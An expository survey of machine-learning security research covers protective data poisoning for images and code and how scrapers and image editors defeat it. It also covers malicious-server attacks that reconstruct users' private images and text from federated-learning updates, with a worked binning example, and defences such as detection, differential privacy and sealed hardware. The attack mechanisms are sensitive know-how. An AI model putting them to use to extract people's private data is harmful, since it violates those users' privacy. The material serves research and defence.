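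The evidence for all of these methods is experimental, and a scraper can always try something the owner did not test. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) gave the first guaranteed upper bound on a scraper's accuracy, which holds with high probability. The bound applies only to models whose parameters are close to those of a model the owner has trained, and a scraper's model may not meet that condition.

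Wang and colleagues also showed that a network trained on images altered by Huang and colleagues' method recovers from about 10% to nearly 80% accuracy after brief fine-tuning on 5–10% of the clean data. Training on that much clean data alone gives between 75% and 82%, so the recovery is less of a problem for the data's owner than it appears. The fine-tuning changed the network's parameters surprisingly little.

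Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, tried to make the classes overlap. Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which is above zero whenever the same image could plausibly belong to two classes. Their method alters images within the permitted bound to raise an estimate of this error. A network trained only on a clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.2% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 92.5% when the other half was added after being altered by an older method, but fell to 69.7% when that half was altered by their method instead.

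This is the best result of its kind against mixed data, but the theorem behind it guarantees only that the estimated error of the altered data will not fall. It does not limit how accurate a particular scraper's model can be. A scraper who could identify the altered half could also discard it and return to 91.2% accuracy.

Most of this research assumes that the scraper trains a model from random parameters, but many developers fine-tune a model already trained on other data. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 84.1% after fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 and 61.8% after fine-tuning on images protected by Huang and colleagues' method. Another method had almost no effect, leaving accuracy at 82.7%. A pretrained network can already recognize objects such as dogs, so it relies less on the added noise. The paper's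 main comparison does not include Fowl's adversarial poisons, so how well they would work against a pretrained model is unknown.

Li and colleagues propose a stronger kind of noise. They design the "cat" noise to make the pretrained network classify even a dog photograph as a cat, then add it to the cat photographs. The network can then rely on the noise despite its pretraining, and its accuracy fell to 14.4%.

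*Train in Vain* (2026) extends the idea to software. To protect published code from developers who would fine-tune a language model on it, the method inserts fragments that run but don't change the program's behaviour. The paper reports that altering 10% of a dataset is enough to prevent any meaningful gain from fine-tuning.

### Artists' tools and image generators

The best-known tools for protecting images are Glaze and Nightshade, which artists use against image generators. Glaze makes it harder for a model to copy an artist's style. Nightshade is closer to Fowl's class-targeted attack because it alters a picture so that a generator's internal representation of it no longer matches the caption. Together, the two tools have almost nine million downloads, according to the University of Cambridge.

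The popularity of these tools also helps anyone trying to defeat them. For *LightShed* (2025), Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues ran the public tools on their own images and used the results to train a model to recognise and remove the added noise. The model detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. Foerster told the university that artists who use such tools are "still at risk" of having their work used for training.

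After methods for removing Glaze's noise appeared, the Glaze team released version 2.1, which it said was more resistant. The team also pointed out that removal damages the picture. *GLEAN* (2024) then reported promising results in removing the noise from version 2.1 too. An update cannot protect pictures that a scraper has already downloaded, so the owner has to anticipate future removal methods when posting.

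Those methods now require little skill. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with prompts as simple as "Denoise the image". This worked against six protection schemes, including watermarks and defences against deepfakes. It also beat LightShed on Mist, another tool against style copying. More capable models generally removed the noise better, so protection that works today may weaken as generators improve.

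Neither team tested Fowl's poisons, and a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of how well a generator can imitate a painter. But his method uses the same kind of faint pixel noise, and a scraper with a good image editor could try to remove it before training instead of using adversarial training. Unless the noise survives this cleaning, the 2021 results are a poor guide to how well the method would protect pictures today.

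Pleimling and colleagues tried to design protection that anticipates their own attack by including the editing model in the process that generates the noise, but both of their schemes failed. They see more promise in broad, gradual changes across a picture, which denoising is less likely to remove. VINE, a watermark that already works this way, resisted their attack better, but cropping 0.7% of the image destroyed the watermark.

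## Recovering private data from federated learning updates

Federated learning lets a company train a model on data that stays with its users. To train a phone keyboard, for example, a server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone computes a gradient on what its owner has typed and sends it back, and the server updates the model using the average of these gradients. Hospitals can train on patient records in the same way.

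### Why averaging seemed safe

A phone computes its gradient from private data, so the gradient can reveal some of that data. A server can start with a random image, compute the gradient that image would produce, and adjust the image until its gradient matches the one a user sent. This works for one or a few images, but gets much harder as an update covers more. Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) report in *Robbing the Fed* that the best attack of this kind recovered only 28% of a batch of 48 ImageNet photographs, even by a generous measure.

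Researchers therefore tended to regard averaging as the main source of security in federated learning. Secure aggregation strengthens this protection with cryptography, so the server learns only the sum of many users' updates. In the simplest version, each pair of phones agrees on a random number, then one phone adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. The random numbers make each update look like noise but cancel in the sum.

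The older attacks assume a passive server, which follows the protocol and analyses the updates it receives. An active, or malicious, server alters the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more. Fowl and colleagues consider the passive assumption contrived when the server's operator wants the data, since the operator could easily change the server's behaviour to get it.

### Sorting images by brightness

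The attack in *Robbing the Fed* relies on a known property of linear layers. Each unit i in such a layer multiplies the input x by a row of weights wᵢ and adds a bias bᵢ. If gᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's output, then

gradient for wᵢ = gᵢ · x, and gradient for bᵢ = gᵢ.

Dividing the first gradient by the second gives exactly x, the user's image. With a batch of images, both gradients are sums over the batch, so the division gives only a weighted blend of the images.

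To separate the images, the server adds a layer in which every unit measures the same property, such as average brightness, but has a different threshold. A unit is active only for images brighter than its threshold, and only those images contribute to its gradient.

Suppose images A, B and C have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the thresholds are 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Suppose also that g is 2 for A, −1 for B and 3 for C, and that one pixel has the values 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 in the three images.

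| Threshold | Active for | Weight gradient for the pixel | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C | 0.2 − 0.6 + 2.4 = 2.0 | 2 − 1 + 3 = 4 |
| 0.4 | B, C | −0.6 + 2.4 = 1.8 | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| 0.7 | C | 2.4 | 3 |

Subtracting the second row from the first leaves 0.2 and 2, and 0.2/2 = 0.1, the pixel's value in A. Subtracting the third row from the second leaves −0.6 and −1, and −0.6/−1 = 0.6, the value in B. The third row alone gives 2.4/3 = 0.8, the value in C. The server repeats this for every pixel. Averaging doesn't prevent this, because it divides both gradients by the same number, which cancels out.

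The gap between neighbouring thresholds is a bin, and the method fails when two images share one. A fourth image with brightness 0.6 would fall in B's bin, and the server would recover a blend of the two. The server must also make the next layer treat all the units alike, so that each image has the same g for every unit. To space the thresholds well, it must know roughly how brightness varies among users' images. Fowl and colleagues could estimate this closely from 0.1% of ImageNet.

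### How much the server recovers

In the main experiment, a user computed one update on 64 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-18 with a 128-bin layer in front. About 66% of the reconstructions were closer to their own original than to any other image of the same class in a large reference set. Using a different measurement, based on a wave pattern across the image, raised this to 80%. An older attack by a passive server reached 6% on the same batch. On text, the method recovered 110 of 128 sentences perfectly with 512 bins.

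The paper's theory predicts a lower rate. It says that an attacker needs 156 bins to recover just over half of 64 images perfectly. But if each image falls independently into one of 156 equally likely bins, the chance that none of the other 63 lands in its bin is

(1 − 1/156)⁶³ ≈ 67%.

The difference comes from the proof in the appendix, which counts the ways to distribute 64 images among the bins and treats every occupancy pattern as equally likely. Equally likely bins do not make the patterns equally likely. Two images in two bins can form three patterns: both left, both right, or one in each. The proof would give each pattern a probability of one third, but the images land in separate bins half the time. For the 128 bins in the experiment, the published formula gives 44% and the independent calculation 61%, which is closer to the measured 66%, although that measure also counts some imperfect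 copies. The attack is therefore stronger than the paper's theorem suggests.

A server with many users may need only one image from each update. It can then merge the bins into two, one of them narrow enough to contain a single image on average. This version of the attack adds about 1% to the number of parameters in a ResNet-18. Fowl and colleagues used it to extract a photograph of a minibus from an update averaged over 16,384 images. The copy was exact to the limits of the computer's arithmetic, and the licence plate was legible.

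They estimated that this would work on one batch in four, regardless of batch size. That figure follows from the same counting assumption. If the images are independent, the chance approaches 1/e, or about 37%. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023) credit the corrected figure to *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022), a later paper that Fowl co-authored.

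Secure aggregation still hides which user a recovered photograph came from, but this offers little protection if the photograph shows a face or a licence plate.

### Reading text without changing the design

A phone's software could check the model's architecture and reject a model with an extra layer. In *Decepticons* (2022), Fowl, Geiping and colleagues therefore assume that the software has made this check and that the server can change only the parameters. Their attack targets the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models. It recovers the words, then their positions, and then the sentence each word came from.

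Recovering the words requires no tampering. A language model stores a table with a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and the gradient for that table is largest in the rows for tokens the user typed. The size of the gradient in each row also indicates how often that token occurred. The group recovered the tokens in a 13,824-token update from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 93% accuracy.

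A Transformer adds a position vector to each token's vector, and the server uses this to find the order of the tokens. It resets the model's large linear layers so that they sort items into bins by a random measurement instead of brightness. Each bin that catches a single item yields the sum of one token vector and one position vector. The server knows all the position vectors, so it can find the best match, subtract it, and compare the remainder with the tokens it has already recovered.

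If the user wrote "the cat sat" and "my dog barked", the server has now recovered each word and its position, but not which words belong to the same sentence. Attention is the only part of a Transformer in which words from the same sentence interact. The server sets it to add part of the vector of each sentence's first word to the vectors of the other words in that sentence. The vectors for "cat" and "sat" then both contain part of the vector for "the". The server groups words by this shared part, so the grouping can fail when two sentences start with the same word.

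For single sequences of more than 1,000 tokens, the attack on GPT-2 recovered over 90% of the tokens in their exact positions. The accuracy of a leading attack by a passive server, tested on a smaller Transformer, fell below 20% almost as soon as the sequences got longer. When more than 100 users each contributed 32 tokens, *Decepticons* recovered nearly all the words and put over half in the right place. These results assume that the server can switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, accuracy for a 512-token sequence fell from 93% to 81%.

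Two companion papers describe attacks that target particular data instead of recovering as much as possible. Wen and colleagues changed only the parameters of an image classifier so that one example's gradient dominated the average, which let a server reconstruct that example from a batch of any size. In *Panning for Gold in Federated Learning*, Chu, Geiping and colleagues (2023) used a Transformer to extract sequences containing a chosen phrase, such as "my credit card number is", from very large aggregates.

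### Can users catch a dishonest server?

These attacks assume that a server will send its own users a malicious model, which they could inspect. Fowl and colleagues argue in *Decepticons* that the company running the server need not be dishonest. A disgruntled employee or an intruder with brief access could send one malicious model to one group of users and then resume normal training, and the next update would overwrite the evidence. They also expect inspection to fail eventually, because defenders can look only for manipulations they already know about. A check for repeated rows of weights would detect the published attack, but an attacker could evade it by adding a little noise to the rows.

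Garov and colleagues tested how easily users could detect the earlier attacks on images, and their results mostly support the objection. To use the brightness method on an ordinary image network, the server must either put a large linear layer in front, which is obvious, or make the earlier layers pass the image through unchanged. The second option requires setting about 98% of a ResNet-18's weights by hand to values that never occur in normal training. Users can detect the attack in *Fishing for User Data* from the gradient, where one example visibly outweighs the rest. Garov and colleagues accept that such attacks were a real threat before anyone knew their principles.

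They then built an attack called SEER to avoid both giveaways. The server trains the malicious model together with a secret decoder, using data similar to the users'. No example stands out in the gradient itself, but the decoder removes the contribution of every image except one, for example the brightest, and reconstructs that one. On batches of up to 512 small images, SEER recovered a good copy of one image in 87% to 99% of batches. Under secure aggregation with four or eight users, the rate fell to between 41% and 61%. In a comparison on 100 batches, SEER recovered an image undetected from 90 and the best version of the *Fishing* attack from 8, though Garov and colleagues had devised the detectors themselves.

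Later work produced better detectors. In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) examined four attacks considered stealthy, including SEER and *Geminio* (2024), which lets the server describe in words the kind of image to recover. They found that users could detect all four by looking for improbable patterns in the weights and abnormal behaviour in the loss and gradients. For these checks, a phone only needs to keep its own model from the last round it joined. In *Hear No Evil*, Wang and Li (2025) argue that malicious-server attacks are so limited in practice that special detection may not be necessary, though they offer a check that runs before local training.

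A check at that stage lets the phone refuse to reply, which weakens the argument that a malicious model disappears after one round. However, the eight attacks that Carletti and colleagues list do not include the text attacks *Decepticons* and *Panning for Gold*, and companies have used federated learning most for text. Passing tests against known image attacks is weak evidence that a check would protect what people type on a phone keyboard.

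The newest attacks are mostly designed for servers that cannot alter the architecture. *ARES* (2026) changes only weights and biases, and relies on images, sound and text usually having a compact mathematical description. *No More Guessing* (2026) recovers rows of tables, such as numerical records, and can certify that a bin contained exactly one record. This is useful because an attacker cannot judge a reconstructed row of figures by eye, as they could a photograph. The attack also works without the sample of similar data that *Robbing the Fed* and SEER use.

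*FedCVESA* (2026) gives the server more control than any of these attacks do. The server adds a term to the users' training objective that gradually writes chosen private examples into the model's parameters, where the server can read them. This requires phones to run a loss function the server has tampered with, which the secure software assumed in *Decepticons* would presumably block.

### Noise on the phone and Google's sealed servers

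Differential privacy can protect users without anyone having to recognise an attack. In the local version, each phone adds noise to its update before sending it, so users don't have to trust the server. Fowl and colleagues call differential privacy the more promising defence, but warn that the local version makes models noticeably less useful. They also warn that differential privacy tends to reduce accuracy most for underrepresented groups.

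Much of the loss comes from adding noise on every phone. If each of n phones adds noise of size σ, the average contains noise of about σ/√n. If a trusted server instead added the noise once, to the total, the average would contain only σ/n. With 10,000 phones, the average is 100 times noisier when the phones add the noise, for roughly the same privacy guarantee.

Small amounts of noise do not help much. In *Robbing the Fed*, private images remained visible with noise of 0.01 on the gradients. When Garov and colleagues tested the SEER attack against differentially private training, it still succeeded on 84% of batches at a noise level of 0.005, but failed on all of them at 0.01. They consider the noise needed to stop the attack impractical, but these tests measured only the attack's success, not the accuracy of a model trained with that much noise.

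Google has since moved the training from phones to its own servers. In its older system, phones computed gradients and relied on secure aggregation and noise for privacy. An owner could, with considerable effort, inspect the software on the phone, but nobody outside Google could verify what the server did. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe the replacement in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. It now trains models for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. Phones encrypt the training data itself and upload it, and the servers train on it inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that the machine's operator cannot look into and that can prove which program they are running.

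Before uploading, a phone checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to use its data. A separate key service, also in sealed hardware, releases the decryption keys only to those programs. Outsiders can read the code and confirm that it adds noise before releasing a result. The server now collects all the uploads before training starts, so it can use each phone's data equally often and space those uses as far apart as possible. This schedule balances privacy and accuracy better than the old one, which depended on when phones were available. Daly and colleagues report faster training and better accuracy with stronger privacy guarantees.

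The design also guards against a dishonest operator who might crash and rerun a training round many times to collect several noisy versions of one result and average out the noise. If a program releases results every 10 rounds and fails in round 206, the system lets it restart only from the end of any round from 200 to 205, so it cannot release an earlier result twice.

Fowl's attacks require the server to see a gradient, but here the operator sees only the noisy results. The operator can still supply some parameters while the program runs, which may allow them to supply a malicious starting model, but the noise would limit what it could reveal about any one user. Sealed hardware that only adds up the updates gives weaker protection. Meta's Papaya system, described in 2022, computes gradients on phones and combines them in such hardware. Like secure aggregation, this approach would not by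 itself stop an attack that extracts one image from the total.

Google used the same approach for statistics before using it for training. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets outsiders verify that all processing happens in sealed hardware and that every released result has differential privacy. But Google Research states in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* that these guarantees are "subject to the correctness of" the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the current generation of this hardware has known security limitations. A breach would also expose more than in the old system, because the servers now hold users' encrypted training data instead of only receiving gradients.
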